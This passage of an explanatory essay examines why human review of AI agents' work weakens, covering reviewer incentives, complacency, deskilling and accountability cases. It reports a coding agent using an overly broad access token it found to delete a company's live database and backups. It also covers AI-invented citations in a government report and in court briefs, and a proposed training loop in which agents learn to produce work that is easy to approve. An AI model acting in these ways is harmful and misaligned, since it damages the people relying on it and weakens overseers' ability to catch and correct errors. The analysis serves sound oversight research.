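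Checking can also decline among reviewers who never get tired or bored. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School explain why in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, they argue that reviewers of a reliable AI spend effort on outputs that are almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply as errors become rare.

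*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a general version of the model. An employer gives a reviewer an AI with a known error rate. The reviewer chooses how much effort to put in, which the employer can't observe. More effort is a greater burden on the reviewer and catches a larger share of the AI's errors, but each extra bit of effort helps less than the one before. The reviewer never makes a correct output wrong. Pay can't fall below zero, so the employer can't impose fines.

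In the simplest case, the reviewer either checks an output or doesn't. Let c be the cost of checking it, e the error rate and d the detection rate of somebody who does check. If the employer pays a bonus B for each error caught, checking earns B × e × d on average, so it is worth the reviewer's while only if

B > c / (e × d).

Suppose a check takes effort the analyst values at $2 and catches 60% of errors. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the bonus has to exceed 2 / (0.10 × 0.60), or about $33, to make checking worthwhile. If 1% are wrong, it has to exceed about $333.

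This isn't yet a paradox, because the employer pays the larger bonus less often and the average cost stays at $2 per output. The total bill rises when the employer sees only whether the final output is right and pays for each correct one. A check still improves the chance of a correct output by e × d, so the payment has to exceed the same threshold, but now it is due on nearly every output:

| Error rate | Minimum payment | Average cost per output if only caught errors earn it | Average cost per output if every correct output earns it |
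|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $33 | $2 | $32 |
| 1% | $333 | $2 | $332 |
| 0.1% | $3,333 | $2 | $3,332 |

At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer paid for correct outputs would earn $330 per output on average without checking anything. Checking would add only $2, so nearly all the pay rewards the AI's accuracy.

Yin and colleagues prove that if a reviewer earns a fixed payment for each correct output, the expected cost of sustaining any given level of reviewer effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the agent's error rate. They also prove a weaker limit for every payment scheme that depends only on whether the final outputs are correct and never pays less for more correct work, including random spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the minimum cost under these schemes grows with the logarithm of 1/e. When the error rate falls from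 10% to 0.1%, 1/e grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. Another of these schemes might therefore cost far less than a fixed payment per correct output, but its cost would still rise without limit as the error rate approached zero, unless the employer planted errors.

A bonus for caught errors avoids the limit because it also depends on what the AI produced before the reviewer changed it. But at an error rate of 0.1%, an analyst who checked 1,000 outputs, with a 60% chance of catching each error, would have a 55% chance of catching nothing and earning no bonus. Few people would accept that without extra pay for the risk. She might also be tempted to "correct" prices that were right, so somebody would have to verify each correction.

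Most office workers earn a salary and check work partly out of pride or fear of embarrassment, but the same logic applies to blame. If missed errors become ten times rarer, so do the occasions for blame, and each one has to hurt ten times as much to have the same effect. The model leaves out people who check because they think they should, so the mathematics doesn't establish Knowledge at Wharton's confident empirical claim that professional norms can't sustain attention by themselves.

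Some experimental evidence suggests that incentives affect how people check AI work. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people without a reason to verify an AI's recommendations accepted them by default, even when their own judgement would have been better. Bonuses that varied with the AI's confidence improved the combined results of people and AI. They also made the work more mentally demanding, and participants completed fewer tasks, so an employer would lose output as well as paying the bonuses.

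### When a better agent lets more errors through

Weaker checking can cancel out an improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs with a 10% error rate, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Of the 100 errors, 40 get through. If a better agent halves the error rate to 5%, but reviewers relax and catch only 10% of the errors, 45 of the 50 errors get through, five more than before.

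The better agent leaves fewer errors only if

e₂ × (1 − d₂) < e₁ × (1 − d₁),

where e₁ and d₁ are the old error and detection rates and e₂ and d₂ the new ones. In the example, the right-hand side is 4%. With a 5% error rate, reviewers have to catch more than 20% of the errors to come out ahead. If the error rate falls below 4%, there will be fewer than 40 errors in total, so the result improves even if nobody checks anything.

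Weaker checking can therefore undo more of an agent's improvement if reviewers used to check well. Reviewers who caught 90% of errors would need an agent ten times as reliable before they could stop checking without letting more errors through, while a modest improvement would be enough for those who caught only 10%. By this reasoning, complacency is most dangerous in workplaces that used to check thoroughly.

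The inequality compares errors per output, but the team may also produce more outputs with a better agent. If that agent has an error rate of 3% and nobody checks its work, 30 errors get through per 1,000 outputs, down from 40. If the team then produces 2,000 outputs, 60 errors get through. Whether that is an improvement depends on the value of the extra work.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers with limited capacity decide how much effort to put into each project. Putting less effort into each leaves time for more projects. In this model, when workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI always improves the total result, even though they put less effort into each project. When they overrate the AI, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a better AI makes the total result worse. When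 they underrate it, they still gain from a better AI, but more slowly.

In this model, checking less does harm only when people cut back further than the AI's ability justifies. We can't learn from the model how often people make that mistake. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced developers believed AI had saved them time when it had made them 19% slower. Those developers were misjudging speed, and their tools are now out of date, but the result suggests that people who use an AI regularly can still misjudge it.

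### Is it rational to skim when little is at stake?

A check is worth making if it prevents more loss than it costs. If a missed error causes a loss L, then a check saves e × d × L on average, and it pays for itself only if

L > c / (e × d).

This is the same threshold as the minimum bonus for catching an error. If a check costs $2 and catches 60% of errors, the analyst should check an output from an agent with a 10% error rate when a mistake would cost more than $33. At a 1% error rate, the mistake would have to cost more than $333. A wrong price for printer paper probably wouldn't cost that much, but one that decides which supplier gets a $50,000 contract probably would. So skimming can be the right decision, and it is right more often when the agent makes fewer errors.

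Some evidence supports this. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to accept the AI's answer when it was confident and send uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's predictions in those uncertain cases added almost nothing. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites the same experiment as showing that leaving everything to the AI beat combining it with people. Both findings can be true if people made results worse on the confident cases but helped on the uncertain ones. The February study found that average human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

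Most of what agents do may also be easy to undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But a task can involve many actions, and at that rate a run of 100 would contain 0.8 irreversible ones on average. A reviewer who skims the run may therefore miss an irreversible action.

The argument for skimming also assumes that people save their attention for high-stakes cases, but the evidence is mixed. Users' willingness to reject plans suggests they examine some decisions more closely than others. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the commands that should have stood out, although they had little to lose personally. On Anthropic's public platform, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. This is the opposite of what would happen if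 people gave harder tasks more attention, although complexity isn't the same as risk, and approving each step is harder in a long task.

How much people check an AI's work may depend more on their trust in it than on the stakes. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported thinking less critically about it, while those more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically. Because the survey relied on workers' accounts of their own behaviour, it can't show that trust caused the lower effort. It also can't show that the trust was misplaced, since people may reasonably trust an AI more on tasks it does well. But if trust does guide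 checking, skimming is rational only when that trust is accurate.

People often have to base their trust in an agent on the errors they find, so checking less carefully can make the agent seem more reliable. Suppose an agent gets 50 of every 1,000 prices wrong and never improves. While an analyst checks carefully and catches 60% of the errors, she finds 30, so the agent seems to be wrong 3% of the time. Once she relaxes and catches only 10%, she finds 5, and the agent seems to be wrong 0.5% of the time. It now seems six times more reliable, which gives her a reason to check even less. She would need another source of information about the errors, such as complaints from suppliers or an occasional careful audit, to find out that the agent hadn't improved.

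Skimming can make sense for the analyst even when it doesn't for her employer, because she saves the two dollars' worth of effort while the employer pays for the wrong contract. The calculation also treats each error as separate. If the agent mistakes euros for dollars on every invoice from one supplier, each error may be too small to justify a check, but together they could change which supplier looks cheapest.

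## Can people judge work they no longer do themselves?

A reviewer with the time and a good reason to check an agent's work must still be able to recognize a mistake. In Dissanayake's experiment, advanced programmers fixed silent defects more than three times as often as beginners did. People mostly gain that expertise by doing the work, which the agent now does for them. Bainbridge (1983) described the same problem in *Ironies of Automation*, arguing that automating a job removes the practice its human operator will need when the automation fails.

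Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over if it went wrong, two jobs that turned out to be harder than they sounded.

Manual skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. After long enough monitoring an automated plant, the same operator will overshoot and make it swing back and forth, as a novice would, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy corrections.

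Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process works by trying things and seeing what happens, so they retain little from classroom lessons without practice. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that knowledge. People take over only when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal even though they have had less practice. Monitoring is just as hard, because if a computer makes decisions faster and better than the operator, the operator can't check each one and can only judge whether they seem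 acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Some of these steps depend on the control room setting. Smooth adjustments and sudden takeovers matter there because the plant keeps running while the operator thinks. The purchasing analyst's spreadsheet doesn't change while she checks it, so she can spend an afternoon working out what the agent did. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers without time pressure, though the analyst would be under that pressure if the agent were emailing suppliers as she watched. The step about knowledge doesn't depend on machinery. But Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and examples and didn't test the whole argument, so it needs evidence from people who work with AI.

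### Fading, never learning and losing track

People who worry about "deskilling" often mean different things by it. At least three kinds of loss could make someone a worse reviewer, and the evidence for each comes from a different place:

| Loss | In the purchasing department | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| An existing skill fades | The analyst compared prices by hand for ten years but no longer notices odd ones | Studies of doctors, with conflicting results |
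| A beginner never acquires the skill | A new colleague has only ever approved the agent's comparisons | One randomised experiment lasting about an hour |
| A skilled person loses track of a project | The analyst knows purchasing well but not how this spreadsheet came about | Interviews with software developers |

Losing track of a project is probably the easiest problem to fix, since a skilled person can catch up by reading for an hour or a day. It may also be the most common. Even experienced developers in Dhanorkar's interviews had trouble keeping track of agents' code. The interviews don't show how much understanding people lose, or how often this leads them to miss an error. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would measure that loss more directly.

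### Learning a new skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using AI while learning affects what people learn. They recruited 52 developers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to work on two programming tasks with Trio, and could use instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI, with 14 questions worth 27 points on finding faults, reading code and understanding concepts.

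The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the 27 available. The effect size (Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples) was 0.74, with p = 0.010. If scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, the chance that a random person from the group without AI beats a random person from the AI group is

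Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.52) ≈ 70%,

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a given point. With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large.

The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the group finished both tasks, while four people without AI ran out of time.

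The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin put this down to practice. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the median AI user ran into one. This fits Bainbridge's claim that knowledge grows through use and feedback, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question.

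They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
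| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people in the top and bottom rows all let the AI write their code, but those in the bottom row then spent a few minutes making sure they understood it. Those minutes may not explain the difference of 47 percentage points between the rows. The two rows contain six people in all, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, rightly calls such subgroups too small to support conclusions on their own. The participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway.

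More than half of the participants had at least seven years' programming experience, so the experiment is about experienced people learning something new, like the developer who released a feature in an unfamiliar language, and only indirectly about novices. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and answered questions in a chat. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they require even less participation, which is plausible but untested. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would have learned over months in a job, where they would have had more reason to try.

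Anthropic, which supported the research, says it tested whether people understood the code they had just written. The quiz covered the concepts behind that code, so it gives little direct evidence about losing track of a particular project. No one in the experiment reviewed an agent's work either, although people who did worse at finding faults in the quiz would probably also do worse at finding them in a pull request.

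### Where the next reviewers will come from

If beginners do learn less, employers may not find out for years. *Vibe Coding* warns that companies that stop hiring junior developers today will have no senior ones in five to ten years. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that juniors who are hired, but whose learning suffered in 2025, would not be expected to do senior design work until 2030 to 2035. Both are forecasts, and they rely heavily on Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Because of the delay, good results today, such as the flat revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied, are only weak evidence against them. The people reviewing code there may have learned to program before agents existed.

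There is some evidence that people are getting less practice. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers' own accounts suggest that they do less debugging by hand and review less of their colleagues' code when they work with AI. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) argues that students now have fewer occasions to build and test their understanding by writing code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a difference in how separate cohorts of learners practise, but its tests could not establish that AI caused it.

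That paper also cites contrary evidence from call-centre workers who had an AI assistant. When the assistant was down, they still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned from it. But they were still dealing with the customers themselves, and an agent would take over that part too.

Employers who want beginners to practise without AI may also struggle to enforce that. In the first trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. In the next trial run, about a quarter still did, even after explicit warnings.

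### Do skilled people get worse?

Much of the debate about fading skills goes back to a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The appointment date then determined whether the system was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared these unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the centres introduced the AI.

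Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The percentages don't measure what share of existing adenomas the doctors caught, because nobody knows how many there were. The rate would also fall if fewer patients had any. AI use was assigned by date only after AI was introduced, so the comparison with the earlier period is a before-and-after comparison, with no group of centres that never got AI. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

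Budzyń and colleagues found that the decline remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so the decline may have happened because doctors were busier and looked more quickly. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period.

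Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. If AI helps doctors and had only weakened their unaided work, the rate with AI should have been higher than the earlier rate. The lower rate would make sense if the patients had changed, or if the doctors had become less careful both with and without AI.

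Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be closer to complacency than lost ability, and doctors might recover from it much faster.

Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, the last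 figure was no different from the first.

This doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were studied over roughly two years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the AI was removed and suggest that any deskilling may be temporary.

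Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

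In the Japanese data, doctors also found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter that points out this difference, suggests that the AI may have distracted doctors with trivial growths. If so, a reviewer can find as many problems as before while missing serious ones. An analyst could likewise correct many typing errors in a spreadsheet but miss that it uses the wrong currency.

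There is little evidence that AI makes skilled people worse at their jobs. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one. But the reassuring results are hard to apply to agents, because all these doctors still performed every examination themselves, with or without marks on the screen, whereas an analyst who hands the whole invoice comparison to an agent gets no practice at it.

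### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. They add that this could in turn affect how agents are trained. If a tired overseer approves a plan because its explanation reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training would favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers would then have even less to keep them alert.

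Nobody has to intend this. It needs only a difference between what developers measure, such as approvals, and what they want, which is correct work that somebody has examined. Mitchell and colleagues label the loop "potential", and its steps have very different support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Using AI weakens attention and skill | Good for attention, mixed for skill |
| Weaker overseers approve more bad work | Likely, since skill and attention both affect detection, but inferred for people who have supervised agents for a long time |
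| Developers train agents on those approvals | Training on human feedback is common, but the weight of approvals from tired users is unknown |
| Agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve | Shown in small models by Wen and colleagues, with part of the result in dispute |
| That work weakens overseers further | Inferred |

The weakest step in Mitchell and colleagues' loop may be the one about training on approvals. They point out that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and take this as a sign that human feedback can't be relied on to correct problems. But this trend would also weaken their loop, because a tired user's approval would have less influence on the next model.

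The evidence also doesn't fully support their slogan. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who let the AI do the work or the checking scored low, while those who questioned what it had written did well. Dissanayake's participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Careful review with feedback may therefore maintain a skill, or even build one. Approving work without examining it seems more likely to degrade the overseer.

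Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons not to count on adaptation, but they don't show that people can't adapt, particularly if they find out which of their approvals were wrong.

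### Managers who can't do the work

Human managers often judge work they cannot do themselves. The head of a hospital may never have operated on anyone, and many company directors could not audit their own accounts. They judge specialists by asking questions and watching the results. If that works with people, a person managing an AI agent may not need to be able to do the agent's job.

Questioning, as a way to check a specialist's work, carries over only partly to agents. A specialist who has guessed usually knows it, and can reveal it by hesitating or answering inconsistently. An agent may explain a mistake as confidently as a correct result, and in the competition that Lane and colleagues studied, written reasons increased agreement without improving decisions. Questions work better when the answer points to evidence outside the agent's own account. Even a manager who has never compared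 prices can usefully ask, "Which invoice does this price come from?", and she can ask an agent 400 times, which might annoy a human specialist.

Judging work by its consequences works when they appear soon and somebody can trace them to their cause. If nobody notices a wrong price for a month, an analyst who skims 96 results a day will have approved about 2,000 more by then. A manager can start a new employee on small jobs and give them more responsibility as their record grows, and the same approach makes sense for agents. But an update to the underlying model may change how an agent behaves, so its old record may no longer apply.

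Managers can also rely on the fact that specialists have passed exams, have colleagues who may notice bad work, and want to keep their jobs. Managers mostly judge people over months and years, and leave single pieces of work to others who understand them. The comparison with managers therefore supports letting a boss decide which tasks to trust an agent with. It gives much less support to approving each result without being able to tell whether it is right.

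Another hopeful view is that reviewers will lose skills they no longer need and move on to more useful ones. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) argues that judgement has replaced writing code as the scarce human ability, and that it includes stating precisely what a program should do and verifying that it does it. Better instructions would prevent some errors, since many of the misreadings that Tang and colleagues found followed an incomplete request. But in most of the *FeatureArc* failures that the researchers examined closely, the specification was explicit, and someone still had to notice that the code didn't match it.

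*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that learning to write precise specifications can't replace learning to code, because a developer who can't read, write and debug code can't say in enough detail what "correct" means. That is convincing for software, where the code itself is what's being judged. In other work, the knowledge needed to judge a result may be separate from the knowledge needed to produce it. The purchasing analyst doesn't have to understand the program her agent wrote to compare prices, but she does have to know that two of her suppliers bill in euros, which she probably learned by handling their invoices.

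In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, developers extended programs that other people had written with or without an AI assistant. The researchers found no evidence that the AI-assisted code was harder to maintain, which counts against the idea that using AI inevitably creates problems for the next developer. But the original developers worked with an assistant rather than approving an agent's finished work, and the experiment didn't test whether they could find faults in the code.

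Results from longer use are less favourable. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) cites a study in which adopting the coding tool Cursor sped up work at first but also led to more complex code and more warnings from automatic checks, which contributed to a later slowdown. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) suggests that agents may be especially prone to this because they can produce new code with little effort, so they tend to add more of it and patch problems locally instead of rethinking the design. It calls for long-term studies of projects to which agents contribute continuously.

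## Who answers for work that was approved without being read?

A reviewer who lacks the time, attention or knowledge to check a result can still approve it, and the reviewer or their employer is then usually responsible for any errors. A consulting report for the Australian government and many court filings show what happens when such errors are discovered. In a third case, an agent deleted a company's database before anyone could approve or reject the deletion.

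### A government report with invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Shortly before Deloitte issued its report, its staff used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited research papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

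Deloitte has given two accounts of its checking. In a letter of 2 September to Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology from its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter suggests that a normal review failed, while the apology suggests that a proper one never took place. Both can be true if somebody looked at the citations without taking the steps the firm required. Staff had given the AI a complete list of sources to work from, so comparing the finished citations with that list should have exposed any source the AI had added.

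The department accepted the report without noticing the errors. According to emails released by the department (DEWR), a welfare academic took concerns about them to a journalist. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) names Christopher Rudge as the person who found them. On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four of the citations. Deloitte then investigated and found more errors.

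Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The public still paid for most of a report that it could not fully trust until Deloitte corrected it.

### Court filings that nobody checked

Lawyers answer for what they sign, no matter who or what wrote it. On 9 September 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court fined the defence lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 over a brief appealing against a murder conviction. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and expected "a bulletproof summary". The brief contained testimony from four nonexistent witnesses and false testimony from three real people. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), drawing on the court's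 order, reports that the brief also misrepresented two real decisions.

Aarons admitted signing and filing the brief without verifying its facts or its law. In August, the court ordered him to explain the false material. It fined him, held him in contempt and referred him to a disciplinary board. Aarons had not told his client, who is serving a life sentence, that the brief was unreliable. The client had to wait for a public defender to take over the appeal.

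Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers shared responsibility for a brief, and the court itself discovered the false authorities in it. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

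Delegating to a person is no defence either. A lawyer in New Mexico bought a brief from a contract lawyer and, according to GovTech, filed it without reading it. At least six of the cases it cited did not exist. The judge fined him $1,500 and ordered him to report himself and the contract lawyer to the authorities that discipline lawyers (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

In cases like these, the other side or the court has to do the checking that the signer skipped. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports a rare attempt to make the signer pay for that work. A federal judge in New York had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, and then ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

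### A deletion that came before any review

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups with a single command, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that it had been working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes, and that the deletion took about nine seconds.

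The cloud company Railway hosted the database, and Abdelwahab describes the incident on its behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, which works like a password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and the agent used it to send Railway a delete command. Anyone who deleted a database on Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours, but when a program sent the same command, Railway deleted the database immediately, with no way to undo it.

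The loss was obvious almost at once. Rental companies could not match arriving customers with their bookings, according to TechRound. The founder of PocketOS described 30 hours of disruption in a widely shared post (Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* sets out the timeline). Railway later recovered the data, and it now holds deletions for 48 hours even when a program sends them. The disruption harmed PocketOS, the rental companies and their customers.

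The errors in the Deloitte report were visible for weeks, and any careful reader could have found them. At PocketOS, reviewing the agent's finished work could only have confirmed that the data was gone. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a working undo would have made it a minor problem. A permission prompt might also have helped, but probably not much, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped so few dangerous commands.

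It's also harder to say who was at fault. Someone had created a token with far more access than the work required and left it where the agent could find it. Railway concedes that its design made that the easiest choice. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and an industry that promotes AI safety faster than it delivers it. When asked to account for the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken. News reports made much of this "confession", but it can't compensate a car rental company affected by the deletion.

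### Why the cases cannot be turned into a rate

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported 1,058 US cases at the start of June, so the US count rose 41% in about four months.

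The figures count decisions in which a court discussed AI hallucinations, although people sometimes quote them as counts of sanctioned lawyers. Vaquill found that 885 of the US entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction, and some entries are just warnings. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the number of fake citations in court filings is necessarily larger than the number of decisions in the database.

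A growing count does not mean that lawyers are getting more careless, because it depends on three quantities:

cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share that a court catches and discusses.

The database can gain more cases each year even as AI-assisted briefs become more reliable. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 such briefs in one year, 2% contain something invented, and courts catch half of those. The database gains 100 cases. If lawyers file 100,000 the next year, only 0.5% contain something invented, and courts still catch half, the database gains 250. That is 2.5 times as many cases, although the risk in each brief has fallen by three quarters. Nobody knows the real number of AI-assisted briefs, the share that contain something invented, or the share of those that courts catch.

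Court filings also have unusually motivated readers, since an opposing lawyer gains from finding a false citation and anyone with a legal database can look one up in a minute. No opposing party checks the purchasing analyst's spreadsheet, so if 18 wrong prices reach her manager, they will probably never appear in a list of AI failures. Deloitte's report happened to reach an academic who knew the field and was willing to call a journalist, and the PocketOS deletion became famous because the founder wrote about it. These cases show that unread work can cause harm and who may bear the consequences. They don't show how often it causes harm, and work that people skimmed without any harm leaves no record.

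### When the reviewer takes the blame

In all of these filings, the lawyer who signed could have looked up the citations. Other reviewers are responsible for results they can do little to change. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame, despite having had limited control over what the system did, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

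Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion centred on their mistakes. Elish argued that the automation deserved more attention, because it had given the pilots little chance to practise and then left them to do the hardest part of the job.

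A later accident shows why the idea is hard to apply. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators criticised Uber's safety practices, which fits Elish's pattern, but they also found that the driver had been looking at a phone for much of the journey. A person can be careless in a job that almost nobody could do well for hours, and blaming them doesn't make the job easier for whoever does it next.

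In *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), the writer Cory Doctorow calls a person who has to serve a machine a "reverse centaur", since a "centaur" in automation is a person helped by a machine. His example is a hospital that buys an AI to read X-rays, dismisses most of its radiologists and has the rest approve the AI's findings at great speed. When the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist who signed takes the blame. Elish's crumple zone can form without anybody planning it, but Doctorow thinks the employer keeps the radiologist in order to absorb the blame.

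The incentive he describes is real, but the three cases don't show an employer acting on it. Deloitte itself paid the refund and apologised. The judge in Delaware spared the lawyer who had seen the brief only at the last minute, which is roughly in line with Elish's argument.

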